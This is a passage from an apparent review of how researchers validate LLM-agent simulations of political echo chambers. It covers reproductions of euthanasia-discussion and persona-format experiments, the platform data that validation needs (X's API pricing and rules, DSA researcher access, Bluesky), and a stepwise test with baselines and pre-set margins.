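Hashemi and Macy conclude that the agents cluster less than people but are more polarised. However, Garimella and Weber's polarisation score, which they use, does not adjust for how many liberals and conservatives there are to follow. With 84% liberals, somebody who followed agents at random would score about 0.69, so most of the agents' score of 0.78 reflects the share of liberals. The agents also could not have matched the human figure for same-group ties, because if 74% of ties stay within a group by chance, complete segregation gives only 1.36 times the chance rate.

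The remaining two measures seem to contradict each other, but both can be true if conservative agents had very few ties. Only about 9% of ties joined a liberal to a conservative, compared with 26% expected by chance. That is an E-I index of about −0.82, as segregated as the survey-based agents. An assortativity of 0.13, however, indicates weak sorting. Assortativity takes account of how many ties each group has, and the cross-group ratio doesn't. The figures fit if conservatives, 16% of the agents, had only 5% or 6% of the connections. They would then hardly have been in an echo chamber, since about four in five of their follows would go to liberals.

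On that reading, agents without an assigned party sort only weakly by politics. Michailidis and colleagues found the same when they deleted the partisan sentences from their personas, though the labels here are also rougher, since an agent that posted five times about politics in a year may not have a stable leaning. The backstory alone predicted whether an agent leaned liberal or conservative with a score of 64%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adding what the agent's neighbours posted and thought raised the score to 69%.

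### What went in and what counted as a match

| Study | Supplied to the agents | What matched | What didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composta and colleagues | Coalition, activity, toxicity, party programmes | Ranking of coalitions by replies within them | Preference for one's own side (in the one combination shown in full), level of toxicity |
| Tomašević and colleagues | Size, turnover, posting rates, links, leanings, toxicity | Size, topics | Dominant users, repeated contact, placement of toxicity |
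| Zhu and colleagues | Creators' descriptions | Ranking of kinds of abuse | Mentions, emojis, length |
| Hashemi and Macy | Creators' descriptions | Following similar accounts | Clustering of toxic and of political accounts |

In the two Y Social studies, the simulations best matched the real platforms on features closely tied to what the researchers had set. The coalitions had the right sizes because the researchers had sampled them from Twitter, and the forum had the right number of users because they had tuned its growth. The agents did worse on behaviour they had to produce themselves, such as preferring their own coalition or returning to the same opponent.

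Toxicity is the exception, because both teams specified it and it still came out wrong. An average or a label such as "moderately" toxic doesn't specify whom an agent should insult, or whether to do so in an opening post or a reply.

The Chirper studies avoid this problem because nobody tuned the agents to match Mastodon or Twitter, although the underlying models may have seen posts from either platform in training. But their human benchmarks come from different populations. Hashemi and Macy's human figures for political sorting describe Twitter users who followed politicians, while Chirper's agents mostly talked about other things, including cats and anime. A difference between the two groups could come from the agents themselves or from the topics each group discusses.

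## Repeating an echo-chamber simulation with small changes

The teams that compared simulated platforms with Twitter, Voat and Mastodon each tested a simulation as its designers had built it. The results might change if another team rebuilt the simulation, or if the same team altered a detail it considered unimportant. Two groups have now tested this with simulated echo chambers, one by rebuilding a published experiment and the other by varying the settings of its own.

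### Fifty agents discuss euthanasia

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Echo Chambers*, placed 50 agents in a network and had them discuss euthanasia for 30 simulated days. GPT-4o mini played every agent. The agents had an age, a gender, an education and random personality traits, but no party affiliation. Their beliefs ranged from −2 (strong opposition) to +2 (strong support) and were evenly spread at the start.

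Each day, an agent exchanges opinions with neighbours in the network whose beliefs lie within two points of its own, summarises what it has heard, updates a long-term memory and states a new belief. The filter is mild because it only separates agents at least three points apart, such as −2 and +1. An agent at 0 can hear all its neighbours. If beliefs are evenly spread over the five whole numbers, the filter separates about a quarter of all pairs.

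Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of network. The first was the small-world network, which Piao and colleagues used. The second was the scale-free network, in which a few hubs have far more connections than the other agents. The third was the random graph, which links agents by chance and has neither hubs nor close local groups.

They used three measures:

- **Polarisation** is the variance of the beliefs, (1/N) Σ (v*i* − mean)². It is 0 if everybody agrees and 4 if half the agents sit at each end of the scale.
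- **Neighbour correlation** is the correlation between each agent's belief and the average belief of its neighbours.
- **Global disagreement** is half the average squared difference between an agent and its neighbours.

Wang and colleagues expect an echo chamber to raise polarisation and neighbour correlation and to lower global disagreement. But these measures are linked. Global disagreement would equal polarisation if neighbours were no more alike than strangers, so it rises as beliefs spread out unless neighbours become more alike fast enough to offset the increase.

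### The agents against two formulas

For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran two classical opinion models on the same networks. One was the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the averaging formula against which Composta and colleagues checked their Italian agents. The other, the bounded confidence model, lets people influence each other only if they already roughly agree. When two opinions differ by no more than a threshold ε,

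new opinion = own opinion + μ × (neighbour's opinion − own opinion)

where μ sets how far a person moves. Beyond the threshold, nothing happens.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model lowered polarisation by 0.22 to 0.24 on all three networks. Bounded confidence lowered it on the small-world network, raised it by 0.24 on the scale-free one and left it unchanged on the random graph. The agents raised polarisation on all three, by 0.58, 0.58 and 0.94. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents simulate the emergence of real echo chambers more accurately than the formulas do.

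That conclusion rests on the growth in the agents' polarisation, which matches earlier research they cite in which polarisation grows alongside echo chambers. They did not compare the agents with records of what real users thought or posted about euthanasia. The Friedkin–Johnsen model could hardly have done better by this standard, because it only averages opinions.

The claim that random graphs resist echo chambers is also shaky. It depends on global disagreement, which rose on the random graph and fell on the other two networks. But polarisation rose most on the random graph, and higher polarisation pushes disagreement up. Neighbour correlation also rose more there than on the small-world network (0.49 compared with 0.40).

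### Rebuilding the experiment

In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this experiment in software that separates a simulation into environment, agents, engine and evaluation, so that researchers can replace one part without changing the others. They kept GPT-4o mini as the model and averaged results over five runs per network. The table shows how much each measure changed during a run.

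| Network | Polarisation | Neighbour correlation | Global disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free, original | +0.58 | +0.67 | −0.47 |
| Scale-free, rebuilt | +0.59 | +0.58 | −0.36 |
| Small-world, original | +0.58 | +0.40 | −0.19 |
| Small-world, rebuilt | +0.52 | +0.30 | +0.02 |
| Random, original | +0.94 | +0.49 | +0.16 |
| Random, rebuilt | +0.46 | +0.35 | +0.05 |

The scale-free result was almost unchanged. On the small-world network, disagreement no longer fell, and on the random graph, polarisation rose only half as much as in the original. Sarangi and colleagues consider this a successful reproduction of the main trends, since beliefs still spread out and neighbours still grew more alike. However, the rebuilt small-world and random networks are nearly indistinguishable, so Wang and colleagues' contrast between a structure that fosters echo chambers and one that resists them has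 mostly disappeared.

Sarangi and colleagues attribute the differences to randomness in the model's answers and to changes in OpenAI's service over time. Rebuilding the simulation is probably not the main cause, because results from Wang and colleagues' own code also differed from the published ones.

Five runs also capture less random variation than they seem to. The published figures imply that the scale-free runs all started with the same beliefs on the same network, where the correlation between neighbours' beliefs was about −0.20. Neighbours happened to start out less alike than strangers, so about a third of the 0.58 rise in correlation only brought it up to zero. Repeating the runs shows that the result doesn't depend on chance in the model's answers, but it doesn't show what would have happened if different agents had been neighbours.

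### Replacing one part at a time

Sarangi and colleagues then changed parts of the simulation on the scale-free network. In most of these versions, agents posted, replied, reposted and liked on a platform resembling Twitter instead of exchanging opinions directly, and a questionnaire recorded their beliefs.

| Version | Polarisation | Neighbour correlation | Global disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
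| Before the first day | 2.13 | −0.20 | 2.59 |
| Rebuilt original | 2.72 | 0.38 | 2.23 |
| Agents mostly see opposing neighbours | 1.80 | 0.41 | 1.56 |
| Twitter-like platform | 2.99 | 0.41 | 2.30 |
| Platform, no reminder of own last belief | 2.70 | 0.30 | 2.27 |
| Platform, simpler memory | 2.64 | 0.19 | 2.38 |
| Platform, simpler memory and no reminder | 2.39 | 0.12 | 2.32 |
| Platform, Qwen3.5-4B instead of GPT-4o mini | 2.61 | −0.11 | 2.84 |

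Showing agents mostly opposing views reduced polarisation to below its starting level. Larooij and Törnberg's survey-based agents had barely responded to a similar change, presumably because their personas told them which party they supported. Here, disagreement between neighbours also fell, but mainly because everybody had moved towards the middle. As a fraction of polarisation, it hardly changed (0.87 compared with 0.82). When agents saw neighbours chosen without regard to belief, polarisation still rose, to 2.43, so filtering by belief strengthens the split but isn't necessary for it.

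The pattern also persisted on the Twitter-like platform, so the direct exchange of opinions is unlikely to have caused it. Two details of the agents mattered more. The original program reminds each agent of its previous opinion when asking for a new one. Without that reminder, agents changed their beliefs more than twice as much at each step and ended up less polarised and less like their neighbours. The reminder resembles the step in Piao and colleagues' simulation that turns an agent's latest position into its identity for the next round, since both give the agent a reason to keep its position. Simplifying the memory weakened the pattern further.

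When Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, replaced the original model, agents became more polarised but did not come to resemble their neighbours, and disagreement between neighbours rose. This result isn't an echo chamber by Wang and colleagues' criteria. Whether a larger model would behave like GPT-4o mini or like Qwen is unknown.

### Frozen opinions on a fixed network

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed changes of opinion by giving 100 agents permanent positions on whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. In each of 15 rounds, about 30% of the agents, chosen at random, saw recent posts by their neighbours and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The researchers ran each setting 30 times on GPT-5.2.

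Because opinions are frozen, polarisation in Wang and colleagues' sense can't change. Ye and colleagues instead measure who reposts and replies to whom. They report assortativity, calculated for positions on regulation instead of votes, and the share of contact within a side. These were the results from May 2026:

| What changed | Assortativity | Contact within a side |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily of the starting network: low, medium, high | 0.14, 0.25, 0.29 | 46%, 54%, 54% |
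| Who occupies the hubs | No significant difference | From 69% (opponents of regulation) to 76% (supporters) |
| Posts in the feed: 5, then 10 | 0.25, 0.28 | 54%, 57% |
| Memory window: 2 rounds, then 4 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Chance of being active: 30%, then 50% | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Homophily unsurprisingly matters, since agents can only respond to their neighbours. Ye and colleagues therefore treat homophily and the choice of hubs as social conditions that a claim about echo chambers should specify, not as flaws in the simulation.

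The hub networks started with homophily in the same range as the medium network's, yet at least 69% of their contact stayed within a side, compared with 54% in the medium network. That gap is wider than any effect in the table. The particular network evidently matters a great deal, and 30 runs on one network don't measure how much.

### The same team, five months later

In October 2026, the team published a larger set of tests in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. The paper uses the same basic set-up and gives detailed figures for three more models. The table shows the change in assortativity, with an asterisk where it was statistically significant.

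| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 posts in the feed instead of 5 | +0.001 | +0.010 | +0.015* | +0.008 |
| Memory window of 4 rounds instead of 2 | −0.009 | +0.063* | +0.080* | +0.092* |
| 50% chance of being active instead of 30% | +0.068* | +0.103* | +0.108* | +0.107* |
| Persona in prose instead of bullet points | −0.194* | −0.002 | −0.035* | −0.023 |

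On GPT-5.2, the effect of feed size disappeared, and the probability of being active now mattered. The October analysis used stricter tests, but these can't fully explain the difference, because the estimates also changed. The May feed-size result may have been due to chance, since it was one of several comparisons made without correcting for multiple testing.

The simulation's settings also suggest that feed size should matter little. Agents have eight neighbours on average, each with a 30% chance of being active in each round, so a two-round window contains at most about 8 × 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 posts from them. If the window determines how far back the feed reaches, as the prompt suggests, most agents rarely have more than five posts to see, and raising the limit to ten would rarely change what they see. More active neighbours or a longer window would add posts, making it easier for an agent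 to find one from its own side.

The memory window had no detectable effect on GPT-5.2 in either paper, but it increased sorting on each of the other three models, so a null result on one model is weak evidence.

Rewriting the persona had the largest effect on GPT-5.2. The bulleted version gives an agent's position as a number with a key, and the prose version describes it in words, for example that the agent strongly opposes regulation. Michailidis and colleagues had reduced sorting by removing partisan content. This change removed nothing, but it lowered assortativity by 0.194, more than the 0.145 difference between the least and most homophilous starting networks in May.

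The rewriting changed whom agents responded to but hardly changed the kind of action they took. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same action in 99.7% of paired decisions but the same target in only 55%. The 55% figure exaggerates the effect, because it counts a pair as disagreeing when the agent wrote an original post both times, and because two runs with identical wording would also differ somewhat. The share of responses that went to the other side is a better measure. Prose raised that share by 5 percentage points on GPT-5.2 but lowered it by 7 points on DeepSeek, so prose does not consistently make agents more open.

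### A bigger shift, in a different game

Ye and colleagues' most striking number comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, not from an echo-chamber simulation. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each gets three points if both cooperate and one if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets five.

Two GPT-5.2 agents played ten rounds, both with a persona that told them to maximise their long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit. They cooperated 98% of the time when the persona was a short paragraph and 23% of the time when it was a bulleted list with nearly the same words. The May paper reports a difference of 76 percentage points and the October paper reports 75. The same format change shifted cooperation by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

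The wording is probably not responsible, because a table with much the same phrases as the bullet list produced 97% cooperation. The game magnifies small differences. One defection gives the other player a reason to defect too, so a slightly more suspicious start can reduce cooperation across all ten rounds. Against four opponents with fixed strategies, the bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27 points on average.

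Interaction between agents can also hide a change in their behaviour. The table changed cooperation by 59 points on average against the fixed opponents, but by only one point when two agents played each other. A simulated platform may therefore give a stable overall result even when the behaviour of individual agents has changed.

The game shows that researchers can't tell by reading two prompts whether a model will treat them as equivalent. But the 76 points aren't an estimate of how fragile echo-chamber simulations are, because agents with frozen opinions on a fixed network have less opportunity to trigger reactions in each other, and rewriting their personas had a smaller effect.

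### Stable and still wrong

Repeated runs rule out chance in the model's answers as the cause of a result. They rule out chance in the starting network only if that network also varies between runs, which it apparently did not in the scale-free reproduction. Changing the design shows which parts of a simulation the result depends on. The rebuilt echo chamber persisted on a new platform but weakened without the reminder of past beliefs, so network structure alone does not fully explain it.

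Agreement between models is harder to interpret because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so four of them may misrepresent partisan behaviour in the same way. The clearest example is the near-total segregation of Michailidis and colleagues' agents with full personas. It held across runs, feeds and models, making it about as stable as any result in this field, but it was still far from the human figures.

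Real discussions also depend on who knows whom and how many people take part, so a simulation that is sensitive to these things isn't necessarily wrong. It's more worrying when the outcome depends on something with no human counterpart, such as the use of bullet points. A simulation without that problem would be consistent, but checking whether it resembles people would still require data about people.

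## The platform data a validation needs

Posts are the easiest records to collect from a social platform, and most comparisons of agents with real users rely on them. Posts can show whether an agent sounds like a Republican, but they give much less evidence of whether it chooses its contacts, favours its own party or treats opponents as a Republican would. Testing those behaviours takes records that researchers seldom have.

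### What each claim needs

An echo chamber depends on what people see, so a test needs both the follow graph (who follows whom) and a record of what each user's feed displayed. Suppose 20% of the accounts a user follows belong to the other party, but the platform fills half the feed with posts from popular strangers, evenly split between the parties. If all accounts post equally often, 35% of the posts in that feed come from the other party, whereas an estimate from the follow graph alone would be 20%.

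Follow records also need dates. When two connected users agree, one may have followed the other because they agreed, or they may have come to agree afterwards. We can't tell which came first from a single snapshot, which also omits ties that people formed and later dropped. Composta and colleagues' agents almost never unfollowed anyone, and we would need dated records to judge how unusual that is.

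To measure users' preference for their own party, researchers need to know which accounts each user could have followed but didn't. A Democrat who follows nine Democrats and one Republican may have picked them from 90 Democrats and 10 Republicans, which shows no preference, or from 50 of each, which shows a strong one. The follow-back experiments on Twitter avoided this problem because the researchers created the accounts and decided who would encounter them.

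Measuring hostility requires replies and quote posts (reposts with a comment added), along with the party of both the writer and the person they are responding to, because a toxicity score doesn't identify the target. The data should also include posts that users deleted or moderators removed, since abusive posts are probably the most likely to disappear. Suppose 80 of 1,000 replies are toxic and 30 of those disappear before anyone collects them. Of the 970 replies left, 50 are toxic, or 5.2%, which is about the rate that Nudo and colleagues found among real replies on X. An agent that wrote toxic replies 8% of the time would match the real users but look far too hostile when compared with the collected data.

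### Working out a user's party

Platforms don't ask users how they vote, so researchers usually have to infer it. One method uses the politicians a user follows or retweets, as Halberstam and Knight did for Twitter and Composta and colleagues did for Italy. It leaves out users who do neither. Another method classifies the language of users' posts, as Nudo and colleagues did with tweets, and needs no other data. But it could classify a Democrat who often attacks Joe Biden from the left as a Republican, and her criticism of her own side would then count as hostility between the parties.

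Linked surveys are more accurate because researchers ask people for their party and username, but the surveys cover only those willing to answer. Voter files, the official lists of registered voters, record party registration in many American states. Researchers match them to accounts by name and place, which fails for pseudonyms and common names, and a registration may be years out of date.

Mislabelling can change measured segregation a great deal. Take a network in which 20% of follows cross party lines, and suppose the method gives 10% of users the wrong party at random. A tie changes category only if exactly one of its two ends has the wrong label, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The measured cross-party share is then

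0.20 × 0.82 + 0.80 × 0.18 = 0.308

If 10% of users have the wrong label, a true cross-group share of 20% is measured as about 31%, and the E-I index moves from −0.60 to −0.38. In general, if a share *e* of users has the wrong label, the measured index is the true one multiplied by (1 − 2*e*)².

| Users with the wrong party | Measured share when 20% of ties really cross | Measured share when 8% really cross |
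|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| 5% | 26% | 16% |
| 10% | 31% | 23% |
| 20% | 39% | 35% |

The last column starts from roughly the share of cross-party ties among Larooij and Törnberg's survey-based agents. With one user in ten mislabelled, a human network as divided as the agents' network would appear to have 23% cross-party ties, slightly more than the human benchmarks of about 21%. Label error could therefore make agents look more segregated than human users when they aren't.

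Label error probably doesn't explain the gap in this case. A state legislator's party is a matter of public record, so the 21.5% that Gopal and colleagues found should contain very little label error. Halberstam and Knight inferred their labels from follows, and errors in such labels tend to lower the cross-party share. For example, ten Democrats might each follow 100 accounts. Nine of them follow 15 Republicans each, and the tenth, a journalist, follows 65. The true cross-party share is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. If researchers label people by the side they follow most, they count the journalist as a Republican with only 35 cross-party follows, and the share drops to 17%.

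Agents' party labels have no such errors, because their personas state their party. For a fair comparison, researchers could ignore the personas and infer each agent's party from the same clues they use for people.

### What X sells and what it forbids

X used to offer two flat-rate plans for its programming interface (API), at $200 and $5,000. Duong (2026) reports in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* that it now charges for each item. In July 2026, X charged half a cent per post and one cent per account in a list of followers or followed accounts. A snapshot of 1,000 users who each follow 500 accounts would cost $5,000, and a network the size of Halberstam and Knight's, with 90 million follows, would cost $900,000. At the price of a post, the 21 million interactions behind Nudo and colleagues' study would cost about $105,000. Collecting them would take seven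 months, because X caps pay-per-use customers at 3 million posts a month. Larger collections need an enterprise contract.

The July price list had no entry for the posts displayed in another user's feed. It listed notifications of new follows and unfollows at one cent each. Researchers who can subscribe to these notifications could date follows and unfollows from the start of a study, but not ties formed earlier.

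X's rules may be a bigger obstacle than its prices. As of April 2026, X's *Restricted use cases* forbids developers to infer a user's political affiliation or store such an inference. It allows aggregate analysis that stores no personal data, but measuring who follows whom by party normally requires storing a party label for each account. Without a user's consent, researchers also can't match an account to third-party records unless those records count as public, and it is unclear whether voter files do.

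Two provisions in X's *Developer Policy*, also from April, affect research on hostility. Anyone who stores posts must delete those that disappear from X, so a compliant archive gradually loses the abusive posts it was meant to record. Researchers also need written permission to publish findings about content that breaks X's rules. X (2025) also bars using its content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model. This seems to rule out fine-tuning a Llama model on real replies, as Münker and colleagues did, if the data came through X's interface.

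### Article 40, Meta and Bluesky

The EU's Digital Services Act offers another route. Article 40 lets eligible researchers request public data directly from a platform and, once a national regulator has vetted them, apply for internal data. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether public data would be enough. Article 40 covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large (European Commission, 2025).

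The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for failures in giving researchers data, according to Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. X then promised eligible researchers free access and faster decisions, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X also promised that its terms would no longer forbid them to scrape public data (collect it automatically from the site). It has six months from mid-July 2026, until January 2027, to make these changes. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission judged the plan insufficient.

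Vetted access is the more valuable route for testing echo chambers, because it covers internal data such as logs of what each user saw. In *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), the European Commission counted 49 applications by 19 May, mostly about illegal content, advertising and AI features. No researcher had obtained any data by then, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

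X limits the data it provides under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to research on systemic risks in the EU. Those risks include harm to elections and civic debate, as Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*, so a study of Italian coalitions would qualify more easily than one of Democrats and Republicans, whom most of the simulations model. X also forbids sharing the data with anyone outside the approved application, so a second team would have to apply for access itself to recheck a result.

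Even researchers with access to platform data may find much of it missing. Bekavac and Palmieri set up accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections and saved every post the platforms recommended. They searched for the same posts in the official research tools. Meta's Content Library, its archive of public posts, lacked 49% of the Instagram posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. It also allowed only 1,000 queries a week, which collecting the comments on a few viral posts would use up. On TikTok, 18% to 23% of the posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political content.

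Their method shows that researchers can record exposure without a platform's help, but it records only what platforms recommend to accounts that researchers run. A real partisan's feed also reflects years of follows and clicks. Stray and colleagues re-ranked volunteers' own feeds in their experiment, which comes closer to the record that a test of echo chambers needs.

Bluesky is the most open of these platforms. Posts, follows, likes and blocks are public, dated records that anyone can download without applying, and blocks are hard to observe elsewhere. However, the records don't include what people saw or which party they support. Bluesky's users also lean well to the left, so a sample would contain few Republicans and few follows or insults across party lines.

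### Datasets that simulations already use

Most teams avoid these obstacles by using collections that others have published.

| Dataset | Contents | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 election corpus from X | 21 million interactions about the presidential election | Users' parties, follows, feeds, posts on other subjects |
| Pushshift | Reddit posts and comments by individual accounts | Users' parties, a follow network, feeds |
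| BluePrint | Bluesky messages grouped by clusters of similar accounts | Individual users, and therefore their parties and follows |

The election corpus links replies to the tweets they answer, which makes it useful for studying hostility. But researchers must infer the party of both authors, which is reliable only for people who post a lot. Nudo and colleagues required 50 tweets per user. Pagan and colleagues, using another collection of X replies, kept only users with at least 20 replies in their test data, so neither sample can represent the many partisans who mostly read.

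Reddit users mainly join communities instead of following one another, so Pushshift's Reddit archive can't support claims about follows. The archive captured many comments soon after they appeared, including some that users later deleted, which helps in studying abuse. Reddit restricted Pushshift in 2023, so recent conversations are harder to get. The Commission designated Reddit as a very large platform in August 2026, and Reddit has until the end of December to meet the added duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

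BluePrint groups users into clusters, which protects their privacy but prevents researchers from checking agents against individual users. Pagan and colleagues had to invent user names for the 59 clusters so that the clusters would fit the rest of their data. An agent that imitates a cluster can match its average tone without resembling any of its members, the weakness that Tonin and colleagues' friendship networks revealed.

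None of the three datasets records what anyone saw, so simulations rely on assumptions about it. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, used a commercial scraper to collect 477,480 real tweets for nearly 14,000 agents to read. They had no real feeds, so the program drew 40 tweets at random for each agent at every step and gave each tweet a random time within the same three days in May 2023. About 10% of the tweets were political, close to a published estimate for real timelines. Random feeds are reasonable for comparing ways of promoting news, which was their purpose. But these feeds don't depend on whom a person follows, so they can't show whether partisans live in echo chambers.

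Bouleimen and colleagues note that researchers turn to simulation partly because platforms restrict public data. These restrictions also make simulations harder to check.

### Imitating people who never agreed to it

Nudo and colleagues gave their agents real users' nicknames, biographies and past tweets. Those users had posted in public, but they hadn't agreed to let a model imitate them. Google hosts Gemini, so the runs on it presumably sent this material to Google. European data protection law treats political opinions as especially sensitive, and X's rules prohibit profiling individuals.

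Given the exaggeration that Nudo and colleagues found, an agent with a real person's name and biography may write abuse that the person never wrote and would reject. If a paper prints that abuse beside the person's original tweet, readers can search for the tweet and find the person. Münker and colleagues withheld their data and fitted models, which protects the people imitated but prevents other researchers from repeating the test.

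Deleted posts would be a problem even with better access to platform data. A person who deletes an insult presumably doesn't want researchers to keep it, but leaving it out makes real users look milder than they were. One compromise is to discard the text and store only its toxicity score and the political parties of the poster and the target. Storing the parties would still need an exception from X's ban on storing inferred politics.

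Recruiting volunteers would solve several of these problems. Participants could state their party, install software that records their feeds and agree to let an agent imitate them. But volunteers would probably be more interested in politics than most users, and the people they argue with wouldn't have consented to take part. Researchers would still have to infer those people's parties. If 10% of those inferences were wrong, researchers would measure a true cross-party share of 20% as 26%, compared with 31% if they had to infer both sides' parties with the same error rate.

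## A validation test, step by step

Better platform data would help only if researchers decided beforehand which result would count against their simulation, and few do. Of the 35 simulations that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, 15 relied solely on a judgement, sometimes made by another language model, that the output looked plausible. Most of the 35 reported a single run. The field is growing quickly. According to *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a Google Scholar search for the subject on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone.

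Several groups have published checklists that together form a test a partisan simulation could fail. Suppose a team wants to apply it to a platform like Larooij and Törnberg's, where 500 agents with survey-based personas post, repost and follow one another.

### Write down the claim

The team should first decide what it wants to conclude, because that determines how much evidence it needs. Ye and colleagues distinguish three levels of claim. An exploratory claim suggests that something might happen and deserves study, for example that hiding follower counts might weaken party sorting. To support such a claim, the team only needs to show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model.

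A mechanism claim explains why something happens, as Larooij and Törnberg did when they attributed echo chambers to platform architecture. Ye and colleagues want such a result to hold when the agents, their memory, the interaction rules, the environment and the outcome measure change. A policy claim, which recommends what a platform or government should do, needs the strongest evidence because readers may mistake a simulated effect for a forecast.

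In *PolicySim*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) train agents on platform data, simulate X and the Chinese platform Weibo, and use an algorithm to search for better ways to recommend posts or limit their reach. They present this as a way to assess policies before real users are exposed to them. Such a search can magnify a simulation's errors. For example, if the agents respond too warmly to polite posts from opponents, the algorithm will tend to choose policies that rely on that error, because those policies score best in the simulation.

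The claim also determines what to measure. Larooij and Törnberg argue that showing that agents write like people adds little to a study of feed algorithms. Before the first run, the team should record the quantity it will compare, the people and period it will use for comparison, and the largest difference it will accept.

### Question the agents before they interact

Michailidis and colleagues' questionnaire belongs here, before any agent has seen a post. If the agents already refuse to follow any opponent, the team can't attribute the later split to the platform.

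But realistic answers don't guarantee realistic interaction. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a small example. Two players each pick 0 or 1 at random, then pick again, and they succeed if their second picks match. The first player always repeats their first pick. If the second player can't see that pick and also repeats their own, they succeed half the time.

Next, the second player sees the first player's pick. Suppose people copy it and always succeed, while a language model picks the opposite and always fails. Human and model players still each pick 1 half the time in every round, so comparing individual picks would show no difference. But revealing the pick raises the success rate by 50 percentage points among people and lowers it by 50 among models. Similarly, a simulated partisan could repost at a realistic rate and still react wrongly to opponents.

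Zheng and colleagues also tested models on 30 classic social experiments, each of which changes one social condition. When asked directly which way the effect would go, the best model scored 0.847 for agreement with the human studies. When agents had to produce the effect through their own actions, the best score was 0.453. The simulations did worse when the chain of causes was longer, and party sorting on a platform involves a long chain of posts, reposts and follows.

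### Test on a later period

A language model's training data ends at a cutoff date. The main human benchmarks for partisan networks are older than the cutoffs of the models in these simulations. Halberstam and Knight's paper on the 2012 Twitter network appeared in 2016, so a model released in 2024 may have been trained on its findings, along with many other descriptions of echo chambers. Larooij and Törnberg call this data leakage. The agents' split may reproduce what social scientists have written about partisans, and if so, the simulation provides no independent evidence.

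Rewording the material does not solve the problem. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites audits that found leakage of 1% to 45% in popular question-answering benchmarks, and research showing that leaked questions raise scores even when paraphrased or translated. Zheng and colleagues' experiments are famous, so the models' high score on direct questions may partly reflect memory.

The team can avoid this by fitting the simulation to one period and testing it on a later one. It might adjust its prompts and feed rules until the agents' follows match real follows from the first half of 2025, then change nothing and compare them with real follows from the first half of 2026. This prevents the team from tuning the simulation to the test data. The model's training should also have ended before 2026, so that the test data could not have been part of it.

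The agents won't know about new candidates or scandals, so the team must supply the news, and a one-sided choice of headlines could produce the expected result by itself. The team also needs a model that stays the same throughout. It can keep its own copy of an open model, whereas a company can change a hosted model without renaming it.

### Compare with simple predictions

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, complain that few simulations are compared with an explicit baseline, meaning a simpler method of predicting the same thing. For party sorting, four baselines are easy enough to include every time.

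| Baseline | Prediction for the E-I index |
|---|---|
| People ignore party | About 0, if the parties are equally large |
| Nothing changes | The figure from the earlier period |
| One homophily setting | The figure from the period used to fit it |
| Ask the language model directly | Its guess, without any agents |

The "nothing changes" baseline is hard to beat because follow networks probably change slowly. If the index was −0.57 one year and −0.56 the next, a simulation that gets −0.58 is off by 0.02, while assuming no change is off by only 0.01. The later period is therefore most useful for testing quantities that changed, such as follows after a platform changed its recommendations.

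A simulation meant for forecasting should predict better than the last baseline, a single question to the same model. Zheng and colleagues' scores show why this baseline matters. If a model predicts the direction of an effect more reliably when asked directly than its agents do in simulation, thousands of simulated turns have made the prediction worse.

### A worked example

Larooij and Törnberg's five runs averaged −0.84 on the E-I index. Their range, from −0.74 to −0.89, implies a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the human benchmark is −0.57, the figure for American state legislators, the gap is 0.27, or 4.5 standard deviations. Ordinary variation between runs can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

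Measuring the gap in standard deviations is a poor test, though, because noisier simulations pass more easily. If the standard deviation had been 0.30, the same average would be within one standard deviation of the benchmark, and the simulation would pass. The team should instead choose an acceptable margin in advance. With a margin of 0.10, the average would have to fall between −0.67 and −0.47, meaning that between 16.5% and 26.5% of ties cross party lines. An average of −0.84 also fails this test.

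The team must also choose the benchmark before seeing its results. Retweets among the same legislators have an index of −0.81, only half a standard deviation from the index for the agents' follows. Since the agents can follow only people they have reposted, a team that chose afterwards could argue that retweets were the right comparison and report a close match.

The legislators serve here only as an illustration. A real test would need follow records from people like those in the personas.

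Now suppose that the agents had averaged exactly −0.57. A rule without any language model can do the same. Take two parties of equal size, and let each person be *h* times as likely to follow a given member of their own party as a given member of the other. Then

cross-party share = 1 / (1 + *h*)

E-I = (1 − *h*) / (1 + *h*)

With *h* = 3.65, 21.5% of follows cross party lines and the index is −0.57. Some value of *h* produces any target between −1 and 1, so the match was guaranteed. Larooij and Törnberg quote the mathematician John von Neumann's joke that he could fit an elephant with four parameters. A simulation with adjustable personas, prompts, feeds and memory has far more parameters than that.

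What matters is how well the fitted rule predicts quantities that nobody used to fit it.

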